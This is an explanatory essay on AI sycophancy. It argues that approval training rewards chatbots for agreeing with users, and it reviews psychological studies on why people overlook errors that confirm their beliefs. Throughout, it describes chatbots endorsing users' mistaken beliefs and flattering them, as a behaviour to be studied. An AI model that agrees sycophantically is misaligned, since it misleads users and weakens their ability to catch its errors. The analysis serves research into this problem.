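# Sycophantic agreement and human checks on what AI says

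## How do people decide whether to believe what they are told?

In AI research, sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, praise or validate its user more than the facts warrant. For example, a chatbot may accept a user's wrong date for a battle or call a weak business plan excellent. One explanation is that people judge what they hear partly by whether it fits what they already believe, and developers train chatbots partly on what people approve of. An answer that agrees with the user may therefore win approval whether or not it is true, and the model may learn to agree. This explanation also implies that users will have trouble catching the resulting errors. Both claims depend on how people evaluate what others tell them, which philosophers and psychologists studied long before chatbots existed.

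### Judging the speaker and judging the message

Sperber, Clément and colleagues (2010) proposed in *Epistemic Vigilance* that humans have a set of mental mechanisms, which they called epistemic vigilance, for guarding against misinformation from others. They argue that listeners usually benefit from believing other people, who know things they do not. But a speaker's interests rarely match the listener's exactly, and sometimes a speaker does best by lying. Listeners without any defence could lose more from lies than they gained from honest reports, and would then do better to stop listening. Since people rely on one another's word all the time, Sperber and colleagues infer that listeners calibrate their trust well enough for both speakers and listeners to benefit from communication.

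Vigilance in this sense is compatible with trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust one another not to collide, yet each tracks the others' paths, mostly without being aware of it, and watches more closely when somebody looks absent-minded or aggressive. On this view, listeners also monitor what they are told at a low level most of the time.

Source vigilance is the part of this monitoring in which listeners judge whether a speaker knows what she is talking about and will report it honestly. Their judgement can depend on the topic and the occasion. They might trust Joan on Japanese prints in general, but trust her less when she is selling one. Such specific judgements take effort, and people often settle for a general impression, which they form very fast. In an experiment that Sperber and colleagues cite, Willis and Todorov (2006) showed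 people photographs of faces. Ratings of trustworthiness after a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings that people gave without a time limit. People are also poor at detecting lies from a speaker's manner, even after training, so source vigilance probably works best when the listener knows something about the speaker's record or motives.

Content vigilance concerns the message itself. Listeners can reject a few messages no matter who says them, such as a logical contradiction or the spoken sentence "I am mute". For nearly everything else, they have to compare the message with what they already believe. Sperber and colleagues call this coherence checking, and a later, plainer name for it is the plausibility check.

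### The plausibility check, step by step

Nobody can check a new claim against everything they believe. Sperber and colleagues suggest that listeners do not have to, because understanding a claim already brings a few related beliefs to mind, and listeners can check the claim against those. Suppose a man believes that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells him that Gil is 22. To see why her remark matters, he draws on what he knows about Gil and about doctors, including that medical training takes many years. These beliefs conflict with what Lucy said, and the conflict triggers a separate process dedicated to assessing whether to believe her.

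When a message conflicts with what a listener believes, his response depends on how confident he is in the speaker and in his own belief. If he has no confidence in the speaker, he rejects the message, as most people would if a drunk in the street told them there was a white elephant around the corner. If the speaker has authority on the point and the listener's own belief is weak, he revises the belief. For example, a listener who had taken Gil for a man in his early twenties changes his mind when Gil says he is 29. If the listener is confident in both, he must give up some of his belief or some of his trust in the speaker, and deciding which usually takes conscious thought. Sperber and colleagues expect people to make the smallest change that restores coherence. Mercier, Majima and colleagues (2019) write in *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* that the more a message conflicts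 with what the listener believes, the more likely he is to reject it.

When a message fits what people already believe, no clash arises to make them assess it. Sperber and colleagues say that people accept a message when their vigilance turns up no reason to doubt it. Maynard (2026) applies this theory to chatbots in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*. Central to his argument is the claim that people monitor what they hear for reasons to doubt it but do not look for reasons to trust it, so they accept a message by default if it gives no cause for doubt.

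Agreement can make a listener more confident in what she already believes, which Sperber and colleagues list among the ways new information can matter to someone. A false statement that matches her belief can therefore escape assessment and also leave her surer of the mistake.

The check also draws only on the beliefs that understanding the sentence has brought to mind. Sperber and colleagues note that a listener who resists a claim may hold other, less active beliefs that would have supported it. The reverse should be true too. A listener may know something that would disprove an agreeable claim and never think of it, because nothing has prompted her to search.

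Sperber and colleagues write that the listener's reliance on coherence "may offer the communicator an opportunity to get past his defences", by which they mean honest argument rather than manipulation. In their example, Barbara thinks that their friend Steve has a new girlfriend, and Andy doubts it. Instead of insisting, Barbara mentions that Steve has been visiting New York a lot. Andy accepts this, sees that it supports Barbara's conclusion, and finds that conclusion more plausible than before. Barbara hides nothing, and Andy can judge the force of the argument for himself.

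Applying the remark to sycophancy therefore extends the theory in a way that Sperber and colleagues did not. The extension is natural, since in both cases the speaker works with what the listener already believes. But Barbara wants to persuade Andy of a conclusion he doubted, so he is skeptical while she argues for it, whereas a sycophant agrees with a conclusion he held from the start.

### Too stubborn or too credulous?

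Hugo Mercier, a cognitive scientist and one of Sperber's co-authors in 2010, has since developed the theory under the name "open vigilance", which he described in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours as a new label for the same idea. The word "open" refers to what he sees as the purpose of checking what we hear, which is to let people safely take in far more information from others than any other ape does. People first check whether a claim is plausible. If it seems implausible, they may still accept it, mainly because of a good argument or trust in the speaker.

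Trust can lead people to accept an answer that looks wrong to them. In a pilot study, Mercier and colleagues asked 151 Americans which of two squiggly lines was longer. On the key pair, 71 percent gave the wrong answer, which was the one that looked right. Participants then saw an answer that supposedly came from earlier participants who had proved accurate, were confident, or formed a majority. Of those who had been wrong, 74 percent changed their minds.

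Mercier thinks that people err more often by rejecting what is true than by accepting what is false. He points out that people who refuse vaccines or believe in conspiracies have all heard the correct version somewhere and rejected it. The same tendency appears in milder cases. When people guess the length of the Nile and then learn another person's guess, they move on average only a third of the way towards it, even though the other person is just as likely to be right.

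Mercier extends this optimism about propaganda to AI. His interviewer at 80,000 Hours sums up his view of stories in which AI makes misinformation radically worse as "mostly nonsense". But his optimism rests on people's resistance to messages meant to change their minds, and sycophantic agreement confirms what they already think. *People Are Less Gullible Than You Think*, his essay in Reason magazine, attributes the success of most misconceptions more to their intuitive appeal than to the skill of the people who promote them. That account leaves room for worry about sycophancy, because it suggests that a falsehood that already feels right needs little help to spread.

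Porot and Mandelbaum, in *Belief*, defend a rival theory that they call the Spinozan view, after the philosopher Spinoza. It holds that people automatically believe whatever they take in, and that rejecting it is a second step that takes effort. Much of the evidence comes from experiments by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues in the early 1990s. Participants read statements about words in the Hopi language, such as "A Monishna is a star", and a signal after each one told them whether it was true or false. When the experimenters distracted participants just as the signal arrived, they later tended to remember false statements as true. In a follow-up, details marked as false in an invented police report influenced the prison sentences that distracted readers recommended. Porot and Mandelbaum add that repeating a statement makes it seem truer, even if it is as absurd as "The Earth is a perfect square".

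Whether people automatically accept what they are told remains disputed. Sperber and colleagues were not persuaded that they do. They argued that participants had no reason to spend effort rejecting the claim that a Monishna is a star, because nothing follows from learning that it is not. When Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005) ran similar experiments with statements whose falsity would be informative, the automatic acceptance disappeared. Mercier's essay in Reason adds that people reject "soft soap is edible" at once, with no sign of believing it first. Porot and Mandelbaum answer that critics usually rely on studies that did not distract participants, although distraction is what should make rejection fail. They also note that fact-checks work better after a false headline than alongside it, as one would expect if rejection is fragile and needs undivided attention.

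The argument about sycophancy does not depend on whether Mercier's theory or the Spinozan view is right, because agreement does not prompt scrutiny on either. Porot and Mandelbaum hold that people are most apt to reject information when they think their beliefs are under attack, and an agreeing message does not challenge those beliefs. The theories differ over tired or distracted readers. If Porot and Mandelbaum are right, such a reader accepts false claims of every kind, and agreeable ones have less of a special advantage. Mercier expects a distracted reader to become more stubborn. In that case she rejects claims that contradict her but still accepts claims that suit her, so false claims that suit her should have a larger advantage over those that don't.

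### Why the gap costs little among people

Among people, a check that ignores falsehoods matching what the listener already believes does little harm, mainly because deceivers usually want the victim to do something she would not otherwise do, such as buy a bad car or lend money to a stranger. To get her to do it, a deceiver has to change one of her beliefs, and the check is good at catching such attempts. He would gain little by telling her what she already thinks, because that would change little. Mercier made the related point to 80,000 Hours that when a listener's existing belief is mistaken, she made that mistake on her own, and communication is not the problem.

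Other people also catch faults that a person misses in her own reasoning. Sperber and colleagues observe that people who reason tend to look for support for their own side. This can work well in a group, because each person argues for their own view and those who disagree look for the faults. When everyone in the group holds the same opinion, nobody looks for the faults, and people grow overconfident or adopt more extreme versions of what they already believed.

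Human flatterers gain from agreeing with people. A courtier or a salesman agrees because he wants to be liked, and he wants to be liked because he is after something else. People can detect that further aim through source vigilance, so they discount a compliment from a salesman who works on commission.

A speaker who earns approval simply by agreeing can benefit without changing anybody's mind. Maynard argues that chatbots also lack the signs by which people recognise a flatterer. A chatbot has no visible stake in whether the user believes it, although the company behind it may have one. He says its agreeableness comes from training, not from a strategy that users might notice. A private conversation with a chatbot also usually has no third party who might object.

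Maynard presents this as a hypothesis and acknowledges that nobody has yet tested it directly. The gap could narrow, because much human wariness is learned, as he notes. People came to discount advertising over the twentieth century, and they may come to discount agreeable chatbots. He also expects users to be more careful when they know the subject well, have been warned, or have seen the chatbot fail.

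### Sycophancy, flattery and approval training

Sycophancy traditionally meant calculated insincerity for personal gain, which presupposes a person with motives, as Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) point out in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*. AI researchers use the word for a pattern of behaviour, without assuming motives. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) traces a popular definition to Sharma and colleagues, who describe sycophancy as a model's tendency to give responses that match the user's beliefs over truthful ones. When people ask for advice, chatbots are 49 percent more likely than a human to affirm the view they already hold, according to Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships*.

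Sycophantic agreement means endorsing what the user believes, whether it is right or wrong. It is distinct from flattery, which means praising the user or their work. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) makes the same distinction, treating agreement as whether the model adopts the user's position and praise as how highly it rates the position or the person.

Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, define sycophantic agreement precisely enough to count it. When a model's answer matches the user's claim, the agreement is genuine if the claim is correct and sycophantic if it is incorrect. For example, if a user believes that 18 − 12 is 5 and the model also answers 5, it agrees sycophantically. If it adds that the user is brilliant, it also flatters them. Vennemeyer and colleagues count only questions that the model answers correctly when nobody has suggested an answer,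 so that they do not mistake ignorance for sycophancy. By intervening inside several models, they could also strengthen or weaken either agreement or praise with little effect on the other, so a finding about flattery may not hold for agreement.

The notation also shows why the user's plausibility check cannot distinguish genuine from sycophantic agreement. The check compares *y* with *c*, which are equal in both cases, and leaves out *y\**, the only quantity that would tell the cases apart.

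Approval training means training a model on human ratings, choices or thumbs-up signals. Developers usually train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer, then use its scores to train the assistant. Reward models can learn the human preference for agreement. *PARROT* (2025) credits Sharma and colleagues with finding that reward models trained on human comparisons favour answers that match users' beliefs.

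### The argument in four claims

Together, these points form an argument with four claims, any of which could be wrong. For instance, raters might look up the facts before they choose an answer, and users might learn to distrust a speaker who always takes their side.

1. **Agreement passes the check.** A statement that fits what the listener already believes produces no clash and so prompts no assessment of its content, whether or not it is true.
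2. **Training rewards what passes.** The people whose approval trains a model rely on the same check as everyone else. An error that suits them costs the model less approval than an error that contradicts them.
3. **Models learn to agree.** Training strengthens whatever earns approval, so over many rounds the model comes to endorse users' beliefs more often than the facts warrant.
4. **Users miss the resulting errors more than others.** Sycophantic agreement produces belief-confirming errors, false statements that fit what the reader already believes. Users should catch these less often than belief-contradicting errors, false statements that conflict with what they believe, because only the second kind gives them a reason to look again.

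## Do people miss errors that support what they already think?

Researchers can test the fourth claim without a chatbot by putting the same mistake into two texts, one that supports readers' views and one that opposes them, and counting how many readers notice it in each. Scientific journals are a good place to try this because they ask experts to look for faults in papers on subjects the experts often have firm opinions about.

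### Errors in papers under review

For *Publication Prejudices* (1977), Mahoney asked 75 psychologists to review a short paper he had made up, and 67 did. All of them had reviewed for the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviourist methods such as rewarding children for classroom work. Critics argued that rewards backfire, because a child who has been rewarded for an activity loses interest in it once the rewards stop. Almost all behaviourists denied this. Mahoney gave some reviewers data that favoured rewards. He gave others the same data with two labels swapped, so that rewards seemed to do harm. The introduction and methods were identical.

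On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers who read the welcome results rated those methods 4.2 on average, while reviewers who read the unwelcome results rated them 2.4.

The evidence about errors came from a typing mistake that Mahoney had overlooked in the methods section. The section described dividing the children into threes but gave their total number as eight, which does not divide by three, and a later table showed 12 children. Of the reviewers who read welcome results, 25 percent pointed out the problem, compared with 71 percent of those who read unwelcome results.

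These percentages represent 3 of the 12 reviewers who read the welcome version and 10 of the 14 who read the other. If one more reviewer of the welcome version had spotted the mistake, the difference would no longer have been statistically significant. Mahoney gave two more groups ambiguous data, with a discussion that interpreted the data as either for or against the behaviourist view. In these groups, reviewers noted the mistake more often when the discussion supported their view (54 percent) than when it did not (29 percent). Groups of 13 and 14 people could easily differ that much by chance. The discussion also made no clear difference to the reviewers' ratings, which were low in both groups. Even so, the reversal is a reason not to rely heavily on the first comparison.

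A fifth group saw no results, and 36 percent of them noted the mistake. That is closer to the figure for welcome results, so unwelcome results might have made reviewers unusually careful, rather than welcome ones making them careless. But this group never saw the table, so they had only one contradiction to find, while the other groups had two.

Emerson, Warme and colleagues later ran a much larger randomised trial with 210 reviewers from two orthopaedic journals, according to *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010), a digest from the European Association of Science Editors (EASE). They wrote two versions of a paper about an invented study, which tested whether one dose of antibiotics before surgery is enough or patients need another 24 hours of them afterwards. One treatment did better in the first version, while neither clearly did in the second. *Journal bias*, a Science News report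 from the conference where the team presented the work, adds that both versions contained the same five subtle errors in the same places. The reviewers had agreed that they might receive a test paper that year, but nobody told them when it came.

According to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*, reviewers found an average of 0.41 of the five errors in the version of a paper with a positive result, and 0.85 in the version that found no difference. Reviewers missed most of the errors in both versions, but they found about half as many in the positive one. They also rated the positive version's methods higher, 8.24 against 7.53, although the two methods sections were the same.

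This trial is better evidence than Mahoney's because it was larger and its errors were deliberate. But it addresses the question less directly, since a positive result is only a stand-in for a confirmed belief. The team chose antibiotics partly because surgeons were still arguing about them, so some reviewers of the positive version presumably disagreed with its result. Reviewers may also have favored that version for other reasons, such as finding a treatment that works more exciting than one that makes no difference.

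Science News describes another study that shows the same difficulty. Povl Riis, a former editor of the Danish Medical Journal, and his colleagues sent Scandinavian reviewers a paper with planted errors, either in English or in their own language. Reviewers rated the English version as stronger and missed more of its errors. Writing a paper in English doesn't make it agree more with a reviewer's medical beliefs, so perhaps any good first impression makes reviewers less watchful, and agreement is one of several ways to create one. Mahoney suspected something similar, because his reviewers' ratings of the methods in the clear-cut versions rose and fell almost exactly with their verdict on the whole paper.

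Both experiments also counted only the errors that reviewers wrote down, so the results don't show whether reviewers missed an error or saw it and didn't report it. A reviewer who likes a paper may notice a slip and decide it is too small to mention, while one who dislikes the paper may report the same slip to support their criticism.

Later work gives some reason to expect smaller effects. Discover magazine covered a preregistered experiment on peer review, in which the researchers committed to their plan in advance, and noted that earlier experiments of this kind had generally found larger biases. Real editorial decisions also look less biased. *Publication bias in editorial decision making* reports that, after adjusting for study quality and type, the odds of publication were 1.3 times as high for positive results as for negative ones, with a margin of error that included no difference.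 However, this finding is about which papers journals accept, so it does not show how many errors reviewers missed.

### Bad arguments for believable conclusions

Logic puzzles are more artificial than peer review, but they allow a cleaner test. Each puzzle has a right answer, and the experimenter can make the conclusion believable or unbelievable without touching the logic. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students puzzles of this kind, most of them hidden in short passages about current affairs. The students had to assume that everything in the passage was true and judge whether a conclusion necessarily followed. One of the puzzles, slightly reworded, goes like this:

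- No addictive things are cheap.
- Some cigarettes are cheap.
- Therefore, some addictive things are not cigarettes.

The conclusion is obviously true, since alcohol is addictive and is not a cigarette, but it does not follow from the premises. If expensive cigarettes were the only addictive things and cheap cigarettes also existed, both premises would hold, but every addictive thing would be a cigarette. The premises do prove that some cigarettes, namely the cheap ones, are not addictive, which hardly anyone believes.

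Evans and colleagues swapped the terms to pair both good and bad logic with believable and unbelievable conclusions. The table shows the percentage of students who accepted each combination.

| Experiment | Students | Valid, believable | Valid, unbelievable | Invalid, believable | Invalid, unbelievable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 | 92 | 46 | 92 | 8 |
| 2 | 64 | 86 | 62 | 66 | 13 |
| 3 | 32 | 91 | 53 | 67 | 6 |

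Students rejected nearly all the bad arguments for conclusions they did not believe. When they did believe the conclusion, at least two-thirds accepted an equally bad argument, and in the first experiment they accepted bad arguments exactly as often as good ones. Repeating the instruction to go by logic alone made little difference in the third experiment. The samples were small, but the pattern appeared three times, and later researchers have found it too. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, tested 157 people, who were slower and less accurate when logic and belief conflicted.

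One natural explanation is that people look at the conclusion first and examine the logic only if they dislike the conclusion. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues call this selective scrutiny in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*. It resembles Sperber and colleagues' account of the plausibility check.

Evans and colleagues considered this explanation and doubted it. In some of their experiments, students thought aloud. They talked about the conclusion without mentioning the premises in 43 percent of the problems with believable conclusions and 38 percent of those with unbelievable ones. This difference fits the explanation but is far too small to account for the gap in acceptance. Even students who started from the premises and worked towards the conclusion accepted 54 percent of the bad arguments for believable conclusions.

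A second explanation, which Newstead and colleagues call misinterpreted necessity, is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow. The premises about cheap cigarettes neither prove nor rule out that some addictive things are not cigarettes. A student who already believes a conclusion and finds nothing in the passage against it may feel justified in saying that it follows. Evans and colleagues thought this could explain their results. Another possible explanation is that their believable conclusions were very believable, while the unbelievable ones were only mildly implausible.

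The two explanations have different consequences for sycophancy. If people don't check the reasoning, a reminder to do so might be enough. If they do check it, but rely on what they already believe wherever the evidence is inconclusive, a reminder will help less. A chatbot's answer leaves many questions open because it seldom includes the facts that would refute it.

However, *Belief-Logic Conflict Resolution in Syllogistic Reasoning*, which measured how long people spent inspecting reasoning problems, argues that people do notice when logic conflicts with their beliefs and then need time to resolve the conflict. Those problems contain everything needed to notice it, whereas someone who reads a false statement that fits their beliefs, such as one about a drug's side effects, has to recall the contrary evidence or look for it.

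Another difference is that the believable conclusions in these puzzles were true, and only the arguments for them were bad. In ordinary life, accepting a weak argument for something true does little harm. The experiments therefore bear most directly on cases in which a chatbot offers poor reasons for what a user already thinks, and less directly on false statements of fact. Whether belief makes the flaw harder to see or only makes people more willing to accept the argument is a separate question.

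### When people stop looking

Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) studied how much evidence people want before they reach a conclusion. In one experiment, people judged a student's intelligence by turning over cards with mostly unflattering information about him, and could stop as soon as they had made up their minds. According to the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, quoted on the blog Decision Science News, people who liked the student kept turning over cards in the hope of finding something nice to say about him, while those who disliked him "turned over a few cards, shrugged and called it a day."

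In another experiment, Ditto and Lopez had students test their own saliva with a strip of paper, supposedly to find out whether they lacked an enzyme. The strip never changed colour. They told some students that an unchanged strip meant they were healthy, and others that it meant they had the deficiency. The second group waited longer before accepting that the test was over and was more likely to repeat it.

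This is the clearest demonstration of how an agreeable error could survive without anyone deciding to ignore it. A student with good news has no reason to dip the strip again, so if the test is faulty she will not find out. Testing again after a worrying result is sensible, but when only the students with bad news do it, only mistakes in that direction get a second look.

Again, these experiments test belief only imperfectly. Students wanted to be healthy, and most probably assumed they were, so the saliva test mixes hope with belief. The card experiment does too, since people tend to think well of those they like. A chatbot's user may likewise both want her business plan to be good and believe that it is. The experiments are weaker evidence about beliefs she has no stake in, such as the date of a battle.

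### The same argument from somebody else

The errors discussed so far were other people's, but when a chatbot agrees with a user, the faulty reasoning may be the user's own. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) found a way to make people judge their own arguments as if they were a stranger's.

Trouche and colleagues gave 237 Americans five short logic problems online. Participants chose an answer to each and wrote down their reason. They then saw the problems again, with an answer and an argument from "another participant", and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers told each participant that she had given a different answer from her real one. They presented her real answer, with the argument she had typed a few minutes earlier, as the other person's.

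About half of the participants reported that they had noticed the switch. Among the rest, 56 percent rejected their own argument. In a second experiment with 174 people, the figure was 58 percent. Participants were fairly good at choosing which arguments to reject. In the first experiment, they rejected 66 percent of their own arguments for wrong answers and 41 percent of those for right answers. In the second, the figures were 69 and 43 percent.

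Participants had shown no such judgement when they wrote the arguments. In the second experiment, they first gave a quick, intuitive answer to each problem and then wrote their reasons. On the problem that the team later manipulated, people changed 17 percent of their wrong answers and 13 percent of their right ones while writing their reasons, which is no real difference. They seem to have been justifying whatever first came to mind. Trouche and colleagues conclude that reasoning is selectively lazy, meaning that people accept their own arguments with little scrutiny but examine those of others, particularly when they disagree with them.

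Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* points out that the analysis left out everyone who noticed the switch, and that these people tended to be better at the problems. Those who remained may just not have been paying much attention to the puzzles or to what they had written. The switch also showed participants who had answered wrongly the correct answer, labelled as their own. Some of the improvement may come from seeing that answer rather than from re-examining the bad argument.

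The main limitation for the question of sycophancy is that the switch made the argument seem both to come from somebody else and to contradict the participant's own answer. Either change could have made the participant more critical, and the experiments did not separate their effects.

### Caution without reasons

In *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018) used a similar trick to study why people who estimate a quantity, such as the length of the Nile, move so little towards another person's estimate. One explanation is that they know the reasons behind their own estimate but not those behind the other, which would make it sensible to stay close to their own.

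To test this, the researchers asked people to estimate life expectancy in eight countries, then showed them another person's estimates and let them revise. They measured the weight each person gave to the advice:

weight of advice = |final estimate − initial estimate| / |advice − initial estimate|

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, 0.5 means they moved halfway toward it, and 1 means they adopted it. In the first experiment, with 99 participants, the average weight on ordinary questions was 0.23.

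On one question, the researchers swapped the labels. If a participant had estimated 65 years, for example, the screen told her that she had said 76 and that somebody else had said 65. Her reasons for her estimate now supported the advice, so if people kept to their opinions because of their reasons, she should have gone back to 65. Among the three-quarters of participants who did not report noticing the change, the average weight on the advice was 0.39, which in this example would put the final answer at about 72. People stayed closer to a number the researchers had made up, because they thought it was theirs, than to the number they had chosen.

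The weight of 0.39 is higher than 0.23, so participants' real opinions did influence them somewhat. Trouche and colleagues suspected that this was because those opinions looked familiar, since people tend to find repeated statements truer. In a second experiment with 100 people, they therefore swapped each participant's answers to two questions, so that the participant had seen both numbers before. The weight on the advice fell to 0.26. Two smaller experiments, with 50 people each, gave weights of 0.29 and 0.22. In the last of these, participants had to answer as fast as they could, which left them little time to invent reasons for the number they thought was theirs. They stuck to it just as firmly.

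Trouche and colleagues interpret this as epistemic vigilance. They argue that people by default discount what others tell them when it conflicts with what they think, and they call this vigilant conservatism. The experiments do not rule out the alternative, that people defend an opinion because it is their own and they overrate their own judgement. Under both accounts, people would stick to their supposed answer even in a hurry. People who estimated badly gave advice as much weight as people who estimated well, but this is only indirect evidence against overconfidence.

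Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel, whom Trouche and colleagues cite, found that people use others' estimates with little bias when they see them before forming an opinion of their own. So people discount advice when it conflicts with something they already think, not merely because it comes from someone else.

### When a chatbot returns the user's own reasoning

Suppose a café owner tells a chatbot that sales fell because she raised her prices, and explains why she thinks so. The chatbot replies with the same explanation, better organised. Her situation now resembles the one in Trouche and colleagues' logic experiments, since she is reading her own argument as if it came from somebody else. But she may still not see its faults.

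But in those experiments the returned argument opposed the answer the participant thought she had given, whereas the chatbot's argument supports what the café owner thinks. None of the studies described here had people read their own argument, attributed to a stranger, in support of their own answer. The nearest evidence comes from the syllogism studies, where students judged arguments they had not written for conclusions they already believed, and accepted most of the bad ones. Trouche and colleagues expect people to examine any argument superficially when they agree with its conclusion, whoever produced it. On that view, the café owner would examine the chatbot's version about as carefully as she examined her own.

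The estimates of life expectancy support the same conclusion. People resisted advice when it differed from what they took to be their own opinion, and a chatbot that repeats a user's opinion gives her nothing to resist. Repetition may also make her slightly more likely to accept the claim, if Trouche and colleagues are right that familiarity drew people back towards their original numbers.

Their experiments suggest a further risk, though this is speculative because they did not involve a chatbot. Between 68 and 84 percent of participants did not report noticing that the researchers had changed their answers, and they then favoured the altered answers over their real ones. Chatbots often restate what a user has said before replying. If a chatbot restates the café owner's guess about prices as a firm conviction, she may believe she held the stronger view all along and begin to defend it.

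According to Trouche and colleagues, laziness about one's own arguments can even be efficient in a discussion. Someone who starts with a rough argument and improves it when the other person objects avoids answering objections nobody would have raised. A business partner who doubted the café owner's explanation might ask whether sales also fell at the café next door, which had kept its prices the same. If a chatbot polishes her explanation instead, she has to raise that question herself, and she has little reason to.

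## Are these errors harder to see, or accepted more easily?

A reader may accept a false statement because she cannot tell it from a true one. Or she may be able to tell them apart fairly well, but apply such a low standard to statements she agrees with that she accepts false ones too. The peer review experiments cannot distinguish between these explanations, because they counted the mistakes that reviewers reported but not the sound passages they objected to. A reviewer who dislikes a paper may find more of its mistakes because he objects to more of its passages, whether or not they are sound. Mahoney's reviewers did rate identical methods lower when the results were unwelcome.

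### Two numbers instead of one

Signal detection theory separates the two explanations mathematically. It requires people to judge true statements as well as false ones. A reader who accepts a true statement scores a hit, and one who accepts a false statement makes a false alarm.

The theory assumes that a reader finds each statement plausible to some degree and accepts those above a threshold. The plausibility ratings of true and false statements form two overlapping bell curves, with true statements seeming more plausible on average. Sensitivity, written d', is the distance between the curves' peaks in standard deviations. The acceptance threshold, written c, is measured from the midpoint between the peaks. The reader is lenient if c is negative and strict if it is positive.

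Researchers calculate both from the percentages of true and false statements that people accept:

d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, so that 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1 and 16 percent becomes −1.

A hypothetical reader has a sensitivity of 1 for every kind of statement, so the peaks for true and false statements are half a standard deviation above and below the midpoint. For statements that confirm her beliefs, her threshold is lenient, at −0.5. This is one standard deviation below the peak for true statements and at the peak for false ones, so she accepts 84 percent of the true statements and 50 percent of the false ones. For statements that contradict her beliefs, her threshold is strict, at +0.5, and she accepts 50 percent of the true statements and 16 percent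 of the false ones.

The last row of the table shows a different case, in which she cannot tell true from false at all when a statement confirms her beliefs.

| Statements | d' | c | True ones accepted | False ones accepted | Errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirming | 1 | −0.5 | 84% | 50% | 50% |
| Contradicting | 1 | +0.5 | 50% | 16% | 84% |
| Confirming, no sensitivity | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |

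In the first two rows, the reader catches far fewer confirming errors than contradicting ones, although she is equally good at telling true from false in both. Her leniency also means she wrongly rejects only 16 percent of true confirming statements, against 50 percent of true contradicting ones. If half of each kind are true, she judges 67 percent of each kind correctly. If most statements that agree with her are true, a lower threshold for accepting them may be reasonable.

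She also catches 50 percent of confirming errors in the last row, but the remedy is different. When only her threshold has shifted, she can correct it by being equally strict with everything. With a threshold of 0 throughout, she would catch 69 percent of errors of both kinds and accept 69 percent of true statements. Without any sensitivity, being stricter doesn't help, because to catch 84 percent of the errors she would also have to reject 84 percent of the true statements. She needs outside information instead, such as a reference book or somebody who knows the subject.

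### The dispute over belief bias

Psychologists have argued about which of these two explanations accounts for students accepting bad arguments for believable conclusions in the logic puzzles. In Evans and colleagues' third experiment, students accepted valid arguments 47 percentage points more often than invalid ones when the conclusion was unbelievable, but only 24 points more often when it was believable. Believable conclusions seem to have halved students' ability to tell valid arguments from invalid ones.

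However, a difference in percentage points can shrink when only the threshold moves. Rotello, Heit and Dubé (2015) illustrate the problem with an imaginary experiment in which people can tell two kinds of item apart equally well in two conditions, but favour one answer more in one condition than in the other. The invented reader above accepts true statements at a rate 34 percentage points higher than false ones at either threshold. If her threshold fell to −1.5, she would accept 98 percent of true statements and 84 percent of false ones, a difference of only 14 points, although her sensitivity would still be 1.

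Applying the formulas to the group percentages for Evans and colleagues' students gives a threshold of about −0.9 for believable conclusions and +0.7 for unbelievable ones, with sensitivities of 0.9 and 1.6 respectively. These differences suggest that both explanations are partly right, but they don't settle the matter. This is a rough calculation from the pooled answers of 32 students, and it assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide. If they are not, a shift in threshold alone can look like a change in sensitivity.

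Dube, Rotello and Heit (2010) avoided that assumption by asking people how confident they were in each answer. Counting only the most confident "valid" answers as acceptances gives the hit and false-alarm rates for a strict threshold, and adding less confident answers gives the rates for more lenient ones. Plotting these pairs of rates produces a curve that shows how well people tell valid from invalid arguments at every level of strictness. According to *The neural correlates of belief bias*, Dube and colleagues showed that the usual statistical analysis did not suit such data, and concluded that a believable conclusion makes people more willing to call an argument valid without making them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

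They based their case partly on the shape of the curve, which bent as signal detection theory predicts. An earlier model of belief bias predicted a straight line. Defenders of that model reanalysed the data in a published reply and argued that the line is straight when people answer only "valid" or "invalid", as they do in most of these experiments.

Later work mostly supports a shift in threshold. Stephens, Dunn and Hayes (2019), in *Belief bias is response bias*, compared two explanations based on signal detection theory and favoured the one in which people are more lenient towards believable arguments. Trippas and colleagues (2013), whose results are also summarised in *The neural correlates of belief bias*, found that believability consistently shifted the threshold, but that it also affected accuracy when people had higher cognitive ability, the puzzles were complex or there was no time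 limit.

The exception may matter for chatbots. People can be selective about where they reason carefully only if they have the ability and the time, and someone reading a long answer at her own pace usually has the time.

### True and false headlines

Research on misinformation addresses the question more directly, because participants judge factual claims rather than logic. *Lazy, not biased* (Pennycook and Rand, 2019) reports two studies in which about 3,400 Americans saw real and fake news headlines, formatted as Facebook posts, and judged how accurate each one was. Some headlines favoured Democrats and others favoured Republicans.

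In both studies, people were slightly better at telling real headlines from fake ones when the headlines suited their politics. They should have been worse at it if agreement made false headlines harder to recognise. People who did well on trick questions with a tempting wrong answer were also better at telling real from fake, whichever side a headline favoured. Pennycook and Rand concluded that people fall for fake news because they do not think enough, rather than because they are partisan.

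These studies measured the difference between people's ratings of real and fake headlines, which reflects sensitivity. A reader who is lenient towards every headline that suits her, real or fake, can show the same difference as an impartial reader. Batailler and colleagues (2022) reanalysed the studies' data with signal detection theory and found a large gap in thresholds.

Gawronski, Ng and Luke then measured both quantities in four experiments with 2,423 people (*Truth Sensitivity and Partisan Bias in Responses to Misinformation*, 2023). Democrats and Republicans read 60 headlines, half of them true, with equal numbers favouring each party. The researchers left out the source because the name of a newspaper or an obscure website can give away the answer. Some participants judged whether each headline was true, and others said whether they would share it.

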